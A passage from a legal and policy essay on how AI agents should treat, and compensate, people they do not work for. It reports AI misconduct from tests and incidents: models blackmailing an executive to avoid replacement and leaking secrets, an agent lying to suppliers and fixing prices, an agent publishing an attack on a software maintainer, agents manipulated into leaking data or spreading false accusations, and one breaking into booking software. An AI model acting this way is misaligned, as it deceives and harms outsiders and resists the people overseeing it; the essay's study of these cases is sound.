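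In two other suits, the victim would have been easy to identify. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

The comparison with a therapist is only partly convincing. Like a therapist, OpenAI invites people to confide in its product, can see what they write and can end the relationship. But it does not diagnose its users, often does not know who they are, and has hundreds of millions of them. The *Tarasoff* court also relied on professional standards for judging whether a patient is dangerous, and chatbot companies have no established equivalent. If the judge applies British Columbia's law, *Tarasoff* will not bind her.

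The claim that ChatGPT helped does not need a special relationship, because it concerns what the company's own product did. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability because its contest had created the danger. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the deaths. For the claim about the police, they would have to show that a call in June 2025 could have prevented an attack nearly eight months later.

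### Privacy and false alarms

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 will discuss and then attempt a serious attack within a year. Software flags 99% of them and one in 10,000 of the other users. Staff read every flagged conversation and forward 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. The company could then report everyone whose case is forwarded, or only those who name a target and describe a plan. Assume the stricter rule keeps half of the forwarded real cases and 1% of the forwarded false ones.

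| Stage | Future attackers | Other people | Share who are future attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the user | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Staff still think the user may be dangerous | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The user has also named a target and described a plan | 45 | 10 | 82% |

If the company reports everyone in the second row, police will visit about 11 harmless people for each future attacker. Many people would accept that to prevent a massacre, but some of the visits would frighten or endanger people in a mental health crisis. The stricter rule avoids nearly all visits to harmless people but misses 55 of the 100 attackers. Better software and reviewers would improve both results, but the company would still have to choose between catching more attackers and sending police to fewer harmless people.

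Reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. In a 2014 study of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided patients who might be violent. This is only one study, it concerns therapy rather than AI, and many things affect murder rates, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings save lives.

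Privacy law is a weaker objection. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what some companies may disclose about their users' messages, but it allows them to tell the authorities in an emergency that could lead to death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

A company's size does not excuse it from reading the conversations its own software flags. A company with a billion users can afford the staff to review the roughly 274 conversations a day in the example. The false alarms are mainly a reason not to require companies to report everything suspicious. They matter less once trained staff have read a particular user's messages and recommended calling the police, as the plaintiffs say happened at OpenAI.

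A duty that depended only on what staff actually knew would encourage companies not to look. A better rule would require a reasonable review of serious alerts, with written criteria for reporting and a record of each decision. Companies can also take precautions that don't involve the police. OpenAI's ban in June 2025 would have been more effective if Van Rootselaar had not been able to open a second account, although stricter identity checks would leave other users with less privacy.

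### False statements about other people

Defamation law protects the people a statement is about, who often have no dealings with its publisher. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I granted two publishing companies an interim injunction against Google. Both belong to the same media group, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above search results, had linked the companies to scams. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), the summaries accused them of running subscription scams and operating under shifting names.

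*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the AI had confused the publishers with other companies. Google argued that users could check the results themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the judges rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own content. According to Security Management (2026), they also held that free speech did not protect the statements, because an algorithm had produced them. Google says it will appeal.

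The ruling goes further than a 2013 decision by Germany's highest civil court about Google's autocomplete feature, which had suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. That court held that Google was liable only if it failed to act after learning of the problem. Google might have lost the Munich case even under this older rule, because it left the summaries uncorrected after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

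A court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon found out that this was untrue and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what the journalist knew. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss.

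The facts explain much of the difference. One sceptical reader saw the claim about Walters, while Google showed its summaries to the public. Walters also wanted damages, while the publishers wanted Google to stop, which German courts can order without proof of carelessness. But the Georgia decision shows how a warning to users can weaken a stranger's claim. If a line saying "AI can make mistakes" were enough, companies could publish almost anything about anyone. Courts should ask whether readers actually rely on such answers, as many clearly do.

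American companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI summaries are different because the system rewrites its sources, much as a newspaper does. He estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower, and most errors defame nobody. But the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

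### How an outsider can get a remedy

A pedestrian hit by a car can write down its number plate, and the police can trace the owner. The owners of the leaked documents have no similar way to find out who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues point out that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that links each agent to an identified person or company, and want organisations to admit only registered agents. Criminals would not register theirs, but a business that followed this rule would know whom to contact when an agent it admitted caused damage. The agent could identify the company behind it without revealing the user's name.

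The company needs an address where people can complain even if they aren't customers. A person should read the complaints and have the power to stop the agent, take down a false statement or warn others whose data may have leaked.

When a company receives a plausible complaint, it should preserve the relevant logs, because many systems delete them automatically. Logs may contain the user's private messages, so the company need not give them directly to the person who complained. Since *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), English courts have been able to order a company caught up in someone else's wrongdoing to reveal who was responsible. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

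Many claims are too small to justify a lawsuit. Someone who loses $3,000 to an identity thief cannot pay an expert to examine an agent's logs. IMDA's group suggested studying simpler procedures for resolving disputes, and presumptions so that people with little bargaining power would not have to prove everything themselves. Voluntary schemes may not be enough, since a company can leave them when the claims become expensive. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says OpenAI walked away from mediation over Tumbler Ridge before 30 more people sued, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

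## How should the system itself treat people it does not work for?

If an agent leaks someone's documents and an identity thief uses them to steal money, the victim would rather the leak had never happened than have a quick way to claim compensation. How much an agent puts strangers at risk depends partly on how its makers trained and instructed it to treat people it does not work for. Nobody can fine or jail an agent, so a standard of conduct for agents is in effect an instruction to their designers, and courts can use it to judge those designers. A company that never tried to make its agent behave decently towards outsiders will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

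### Obeying the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse actions that would be illegal for a human in the same position. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. A human employee may refuse an illegal order or quit out of shame or fear of prison, but software has no such reasons to refuse unless someone trains it to.

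Suppose the manager of the dental practice tells the purchasing agent to find anaesthetic at half the usual price, and the only seller offering that price has no licence to supply prescription drugs. An agent that simply serves its user places the order, while a law-following agent refuses and tells the manager why.

The comparison with a human matters because most laws apply to people and companies, and an agent is neither. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could place legal duties on agents without giving them rights. Alternatively, developers could make agents behave as if existing duties already applied to them. The second option needs no new law, and it would prevent many cases where an agent does something criminal but nobody can be prosecuted under hacking statutes.

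An advantage of this standard is that legislatures and courts write it, not the company that sells the agent. It also covers theft, fraud, threats and hacking, which account for much of the worst behaviour of 2026. But laws differ between countries, often depend on what somebody intended, and can be unclear even to lawyers. An agent that refused whenever it had any doubt would be useless. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow. The law also permits many things that most people would object to if they were done to them.

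### Acting as a reasonable person would

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott argues that the law should treat the same behaviour alike whether it comes from a person or a machine. If an AI system takes over a person's job and causes an accident, the court would compare what the system did with what a reasonable person would have done. The supplier would be liable if the system fell short, and the court would not need to examine the system's design. Once machines are generally safer than people, Abbott would raise the benchmark to what a reasonable machine would do.

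Abbott proposed this as a rule for courts, but it can also serve as a design target. It covers some conduct the law tolerates. For example, a supplier's sales representative might say she is at a funeral and will reply tomorrow. No law stops an agent from sending her 15 more messages that afternoon, but a reasonable buyer would wait.

Comparing an agent to a person helps less when the agent does something no person could do. The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of a draft US bill, gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. One check is harmless, but there are no established norms for checking that often. The bill would let large online platforms set reasonable limits on such traffic and charge companies whose agents exceed them.

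"Reasonable" is also a vague target for an engineer, since juries usually decide what it means after harm has happened. A developer could make the target more concrete by showing records of the agent's behaviour to people in the relevant trade and asking whether they would accept that behaviour from a colleague.

### Following the developer's rules

AI companies already publish rules for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It distinguishes Claude's "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests Claude should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its platform, and users.

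The most demanding rule protecting people Claude does not work for is that it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", although it may withhold information. Askell and Carlsmith also don't want Claude to make defamatory claims about real people, help someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, or, even at a user's request, take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. They generally prefer cultivating good judgement to setting rules, because judgement can cope with situations that no rule anticipates. They concede that clear rules are more predictable and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly.

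OpenAI relies more on rules. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The previous version's rule against lying was narrower and was mainly about not misleading the user.

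Two other changes affect outsiders. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that models must now treat the side effects of their actions as real unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. This could help prevent a repeat of the 2026 test incidents. But OpenAI also moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override, so a user can waive a precaution that protects somebody else. Mowshowitz regrets this move, though it may make little practical difference.

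A general weakness of company rules is that the company writes them and can change them, while the people they protect have no say in them and usually no way to enforce them. But published rules are specific enough to train a model on, and outsiders can check whether the model follows them.

### Lying for the user

Suppose the purchasing agent is negotiating the price of a year's supply of gloves. The practice would pay up to $5,000 and the supplier would accept $4,000, but neither knows the other's limit. Both gain from any price in between, but each extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. If the agent could get a price of $4,500 by bargaining honestly and $4,100 by inventing a quote from a rival, lying would save the practice $400.

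American law allows some deception in negotiations. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods, imposes a general duty of good faith in performing and enforcing agreements but not in negotiating them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?*. Lies about important facts can still be fraud. In 1952 Massachusetts's highest court let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival offer to push up the rent. The professional rules for American lawyers also forbid false statements of material fact, but they generally do not treat a statement about the price a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

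| The agent's move | Agent that follows US law | Reasonable businessperson | Agent that follows Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to say how much the practice would pay | Allowed | Acceptable | Allowed |
| Says the practice can't pay more than $4,200 | Usually allowed | Opinions differ | Not allowed |
| Invents a rival quote of $4,100 | May be fraud | Unacceptable | Not allowed |
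| Promises extra orders that the practice has no plans to place | May be fraud | Unacceptable | Not allowed |

People excuse bluffing about a price limit because the other side cannot check the claim and knows not to rely on it. If both sides bluff, the argument goes, neither is at an unfair disadvantage. An agent that refuses to bluff might then cost its user money, and the user might switch to one that bluffs.

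The argument is weaker for agents than for people because one design decision affects so many deals. If 10,000 practices use the agent and it gains $400 for each by lying, it takes $4 million from suppliers. Suppliers would learn to distrust everything such agents tell them, which would also hurt users whose agents were telling the truth. Askell and Carlsmith similarly argue that because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. They want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. The practice's agent could therefore keep the $5,000 limit secret and bargain hard, but it could not make up a quote.

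Models do not always meet this standard. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, reported on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, promised a customer a refund it never paid, and coordinated prices with competitors. It may have detected that no real person would lose money, but an impatient business owner might give similar instructions.

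### A duty of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner's bill is mainly about protecting users. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has to put another person's interests before their own. The Office of Senator Warner lists what this would mean for an agent acting on a user's behalf:

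- It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions for the user.
- It may not pass its authority on to anyone else without the user's specific consent.

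The company that provides the agent must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies, and no contract can waive these duties. They would help the dental practice if its agent favoured suppliers that paid the agent's developer a commission.

The bill would do much less for everyone else. Platforms could block companies that repeatedly commit fraud, and the FTC would have to develop proposals to prevent agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes from harming businesses and the government. Those proposals would come later, and the instruction to develop them does not mention private individuals, such as the traveller's sister whose passport number a booking agent leaked.

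Loyalty can also conflict with fairness. If the manager tells the agent to invent a rival quote, the agent cannot be honest without disobeying. Human fiduciaries have the same problem, and the law solves it by limiting their loyalty. A lawyer must pursue a client's interests but may not lie to the court on the client's behalf. Congress could similarly amend the bill to say that a user's directions never require an agent to deceive or unlawfully harm anyone else.

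### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent then researched his past work and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated that he felt threatened. It later posted an apology.

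According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly given it broad autonomy to find bugs, propose code changes, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog. The operator used minimal prompts and did not review the post before the agent published it. So the operator had authorised blogging in general but had not asked for an attack on anyone. The operator later came forward anonymously and shared the agent's instructions, which included not standing down when it was right, pushing back against people who tried to intimidate it and, in cruder words, not being obnoxious.

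A duty to obey the law might not have stopped the post. American defamation law mostly targets false statements of fact, and guesses about someone's motives often count as opinion. A reasonable contributor whose work had been rejected might have complained, but would not have published a psychological profile of a volunteer. OpenAI's newer guidance about professional norms supports the same conclusion.

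The agent already had an instruction that covered this behaviour and published the post anyway, so another sentence in the same file would have been weak protection. The safeguard most likely to work was a check outside the model that held back any public post about a named person until the operator had read and confirmed it. This would have taken the operator a few minutes. It would not have stopped an operator who wanted to attack Shambaugh, but it would then have been clear that the operator was to blame.

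### How agents treat people in tests

In simulations published in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had opposing goals. The researchers wrote the other emails to make honest persuasion look hopeless. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%.

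In another version, no one threatened to replace the model, but its instructions to serve American interests conflicted with the company's plans. All 16 models leaked confidential blueprints to a supposed competitor in at least some runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once.

The executive worked for the company that had deployed the agent, but the agent could also harm outsiders. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about the affair and disguised the message as an automated security alert.

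The researchers also tried instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs, and leaks from 96% to 75%. Written instructions helped, but far too little to rely on.

These figures don't show how often agents blackmail people in real life. The researchers searched for prompts that would produce bad behaviour, and at the time Anthropic knew of no real cases. But Opus 4 behaved worse when it seemed to think the situation was real. In a version that asked it to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

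Newer models do better on this scenario. Anthropic has reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, resorted to blackmail in it. This is encouraging, but the scenario is now well known, so a model may recognise it or have learned the right answer to this test.

Giving the model a way to escalate concerns may also help. Francesca Gomez (2025) reran the blackmail scenario with ten models and 66,600 samples. Without safeguards, the models blackmailed the executive in 38.7% of runs on average. When they could escalate to a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%.

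A model can cause harm in pursuit of an ordinary business target, even when nobody threatens to replace it. Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and colleagues at McGill University (2025) built 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach its target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. For example, an agent that schedules deliveries could falsify drivers' rest records to keep lorries on the road, which would endanger other road users. The 12 models they tested broke constraints in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases, and nine of them did so in 30% to 50%. When later asked to judge such actions, the models often recognised them as wrong. Teaching a model what a reasonable person would do is therefore not enough to make it act that way.

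The tests above used invented companies. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, instead set up six working agents with email accounts, a chat service and control of their own isolated machines. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used them, often while trying to trick them. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong:

- An agent refused to give a stranger the social security number contained in an email, but then forwarded the whole email, number included.
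- An agent had promised to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. It could not delete the email that contained the secret, so it disabled its own email program. The email remained on the server.
- A researcher posing as an agent's owner persuaded it to send its contacts a false accusation against an invented person.

Some attacks failed. For example, an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. The study shows that agents can fail when they deal with many people at once, but it was exploratory and does not estimate how often this happens.

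Several of these agents harmed one person by being too helpful to another. An agent can give weight to a stranger's interests without following that stranger's instructions. The agent that forwarded the email should have refused the person who asked for it, to protect the person whose number it contained.

### Should an agent report wrongdoing?

Suppose the purchasing agent notices that the dental practice buys materials for about 40 crowns a year but bills insurers for 400. The agent could stay silent, raise the matter with the manager, or write to the insurers.

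The case for reporting the fraud to outsiders is that the agent may be the only witness not involved in it. A human bookkeeper might call the authorities, and fear of this keeps some businesses honest. If agents never report anything, dishonest businesses have a reason to replace their bookkeepers with agents. The insurers and their customers, who pay for the fraud, may have no other way to find out.

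But the agent sees only part of the business. The practice may get most of its crowns from an outside laboratory and pay for them through another account. Someone with a grudge could send the agent forged invoices, much as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* planted a false accusation. Anthropic's models have sent a false tip to the police during testing. An investigation can ruin an innocent dentist, who could not sue the agent or cross-examine it about its reasons. Businesses would be reluctant to give an agent access to their records if it might report them over a misunderstanding.

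Models would be unreliable informants, because how readily they report people seems to depend on details that have little to do with the strength of the evidence. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 emailed US regulators about apparently falsified drug trial results after its instructions had encouraged it to act boldly. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate of reporting varied widely between families of models, rose when the model was instructed to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex.

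OpenAI and Anthropic have both told their models not to act as whistleblowers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) barred models from enforcing law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Askell and Carlsmith accept that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once a model has exhausted other options. But for now they want Claude to basically rule it out unless its principals have authorised it, because they think Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no established way of handling such reports.

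This is a sensible default at present, but an agent that doesn't report a fraud can still refuse to help with it. The purchasing agent should tell the manager what it has noticed and openly refuse to alter or delete the records. In a larger organisation, it should also be able to alert someone who does not answer to the user. A bank's agent, for example, can pass its suspicions to the compliance staff who already review suspicious payments and decide whether to report them to the authorities.

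An internal channel does not help when the owner of a small practice is committing the fraud. The system provider could offer a second channel, with trained staff who review the evidence and decide whether to contact the authorities. Customers would have to know about this before they connected their records, and a provider acting alone would lose some of them to other products, including some it most needed to watch. If lawmakers want agents to report particular crimes, they will have to impose the same duty on all providers and specify who receives the reports and who compensates people whom an agent wrongly accuses.

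## Who should pay when everyone took care and harm still followed?

Even a well-trained agent with sensible limits will sometimes harm a stranger. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate that risk. Negligence requires carelessness, so when everyone took reasonable care, the injured person has no negligence claim and bears the loss.

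### Alice's case, defendant by defendant

IMDA's group wrote the story of Alice and her assistant so that nobody is obviously at fault. Alice had told the assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive. The cloud provider had industry-standard security, and it was down for maintenance that its service agreement allowed. The break-in cost the provider money by prolonging the outage, and it exposed other customers' documents to identity thieves. Suppose the provider and those customers sue for negligence.

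The claimants first have to show that the defendants owed them a duty of care, and each defendant can argue that its relationship with them was not close enough. The cloud provider is in a slightly better position than its customers because agents were already using its service to open documents.

If a court finds a duty, the claimants have to show what each defendant should have done differently. The table adapts the group's analysis and adds each defendant's likely reply.

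| Defendant | Care it could have taken | How it might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose how often it fails to ask for confirmation | It did all this, and no known method makes a model obey every time |
| Tool provider | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly and clicked where the agent told it to |
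| System provider | Test whether the agent follows instructions and stays within the law; offer approval features; disclose remaining risks | It ran the tests, built the features and warned Alice that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Set clear limits and watch what the agent does | She repeated her instruction with every task, and nobody could expect her to stay awake |
| Cloud provider, if its customers sue it | Keep intruders out, perhaps by blocking automated visitors | It took the measures that were standard in its industry |

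Causation is even harder to prove, because the break-in resulted from a combination of the model's training, the system's design and Alice's prompt, and the claimants would have to show that a particular failing led to it. Some members of the group thought this nearly impossible for the learned parts of a system, since nobody can say how many examples a model needs before it counts as properly trained. In its recorded reasoning, the agent mentioned Alice's instruction and then set it aside, which suggests that a better prompt would have made no difference. That would help Alice more than the claimants, and such reasoning is unreliable evidence.

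Finally, the defendants can argue that the loss is too remote, because breaking into a server was an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from booking a class. The claimants can reply that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. The group considered a similar case, in which a trading agent steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money. The customers' claim is also harder because the identity thieves made their own decision to steal, although courts sometimes hold defendants liable for a crime that their carelessness made likely.

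The remoteness defence has become weaker since IMDA published the story in May 2026. That August, an Australian man was reported to have asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports an allegation that the agent broke into the booking software and took somebody else's place. The person who lost the place had little reason to sue, but a company that sells a booking agent now will struggle to argue that nobody could have imagined this happening.

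A court might also doubt that everyone in Alice's case took care. The system provider could have limited the agent's browser to a list of approved sites, although this would have made the assistant much less useful, which counts against the precaution. In the real incidents of 2026, somebody had usually skipped a simple precaution, such as keeping a separate backup or checking the internet connection. Some apparently residual harm is therefore the result of carelessness that the victim cannot prove. Negligence law leaves the victim with the loss in both cases, but they call for different remedies, because better access to evidence would help only with unproven carelessness.

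### What happens to the last $5,000

The agent in the earlier example has a 3% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss. The developer's safeguard costs $8,000 and the deployer's costs $5,000, and together they reduce the chance to 0.5%. Under Judge Hand's test, neither company has to do more unless it can find another safeguard that is worth its cost. An expected loss of $5,000 a year remains, and in this example all of it falls on outsiders.

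*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares how the two rules affect people who may cause accidents. Both give the developer a reason to buy the $8,000 safeguard. Buying it protects the developer from liability under negligence, and it costs less than the $15,000 in damages it prevents under strict liability. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $5,000 of harm, and this affects how many people use the product.

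Suppose a dental practice gains $3,000 a year from an agent after paying for it and its safeguards, but the agent's expected harm to outsiders is $5,000 a year. Under negligence, the practice uses the agent even though the expected harm exceeds its gain. Under strict liability, the developer adds about $5,000 to its price, so the practice gives up the agent, while another practice that gains $12,000 keeps it. Courts could in theory reach the same result under negligence by asking whether each practice should have used an agent at all. They seldom ask this because they would need to know what the agent was worth to each customer.

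Strict liability also gives developers more reason to invest in safety research. Suppose 1,000 practices use the agent, and a $2 million research project would halve the remaining risk, saving outsiders $2.5 million a year. Under negligence, the developer would receive none of that saving, because no court would call it careless for lacking a method that nobody has invented. Success could even cost the developer money, since courts might then expect it to use the new method. Under strict liability, the project would pay for itself in about ten months.

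The drawback is that a deployer may become less careful if somebody else always pays. If only the developer is liable, the practice can save $5,000 by skipping its safeguard, which would raise the developer's expected damages from $5,000 to $15,000.

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2022) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, operators and victims bear the losses their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen although nobody was negligent. The table applies this rule and two simpler ones to the example.

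| Rule | Who bears the last $5,000 | Does the research pay off for the developer? | Does the deployer buy its safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Outsiders | No | Yes, to avoid liability |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | The developer, and customers through the price | Yes | Not unless the developer insists |
| Manufacturer residual liability | The developer, and customers through the price | Yes | Yes, to avoid liability |

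The third rule gives the best incentives in theory, but someone still has to decide whether the deployer was careless. That dispute could take years, and a victim should not have to wait for the outcome. The law could let the victim collect from the developer first and let the two companies settle the deployer's share afterwards.

All these figures assume that victims can identify the company and prove their losses. If only one victim in four succeeded, strict liability would cost the developer $1,250 a year instead of $5,000, and the research project would take more than three years to pay for itself.

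### The case for strict liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A court can tell whether a company skipped a standard test, but it is much less able to judge whether the company should have spent another year on research or withheld a model, and those decisions may matter most.

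Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent these, because a bankrupt company pays the same whether it caused $10 billion of harm or $10 trillion. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases involving the same kind of danger. For example, if a type of AI system could be expected to cause 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, a court could charge a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost in each smaller case. But nobody knows the ratio. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, so courts or legislatures would have to change that rule first.

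Fairness is another argument for strict liability. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that it would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. IMDA's group suggested asking whether those who bear the risk also receive the benefits. In Alice's case, the people whose documents leaked received no benefit.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants strict liability only for the worst harms. Its model bill, which Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises, sets these thresholds, for a single event or over any 12 months:

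- the death of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be liable. Deployers, users, universities and tool providers would be exempt. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not force smaller companies to reimburse them. For five years, a developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions and uses.

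This would not help the victims in Alice's case, whose losses are far below the thresholds. The threshold for computing power may also soon be outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. The narrow scope addresses the complaint that strict liability would ruin small firms, but it is less clear why a victim's right to payment should depend on how many other people were hurt.

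American courts could in principle adopt strict liability without a new law, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they were unlikely to if they saw AI as socially useful. The Restatement (Third) of Torts reserves strict liability for activities that pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common usage. An agent that books fitness classes fits neither condition well. Members of IMDA's group disagreed about a similar idea. Some compared a misbehaving agent to the water that escaped from the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*, but others hesitated to call agents dangerous things.

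### Objections and replies

Some members of IMDA's group worried that strict liability would have no clear limit. Harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably, unlike damage from an explosion, which stays nearby, and companies facing such open-ended risk might stay out of some markets. The law can address much of this concern by restricting who may claim and for what. One option was to limit claims by counting "hops". In Alice's case, a one-hop limit would compensate the cloud provider but not its customers, and a two-hop limit would include them. Counting hops is simple but somewhat crude, since the customers at the second hop had the least chance to protect themselves. A rule covering anyone whose data, accounts or property the agent directly reached or exposed would suit this case better.

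Another complaint was that strict liability treats a company that invested in tests and guardrails the same as one that did not. This is true of any single accident but not over time. In the running example, a developer can expect to pay $5,000 a year per customer if its customers' agents have both safeguards, and $30,000 if they have neither. Some members also replied that careful companies still chose to release agents they knew to be unpredictable. The complaint has more force for a small company, because one unlucky accident in its first year might put it out of business before the averages matter.

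The objection about innovation is harder to answer, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes may receive only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose human taxi drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and are negligent in half of them, while self-driving taxis have 3. If the self-driving taxi company is strictly liable and human drivers are liable only for negligence, the company pays for 3 crashes and the drivers pay for 2. The self-driving taxis then have higher liability costs despite being safer, and some passengers will stay with human drivers.

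Lawmakers could avoid this by making both strictly liable for injuries to outsiders, or by rewarding the company for the injuries it prevents. Either is easier for cars than for office agents, because nobody has good figures on how often human staff harm outsiders. But uncertainty about the benefits is a poor reason to make a stranger pay for them. If the public gains from wider use of agents, it could share the cost through taxes.

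Strict liability could also discourage companies from looking for problems or admitting them. At a White House meeting on 12 November 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences for delayed notification (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Protecting companies from extra penalties for what they report promptly seems reasonable, but cancelling their duty to compensate victims would encourage disclosure at the victims' expense.

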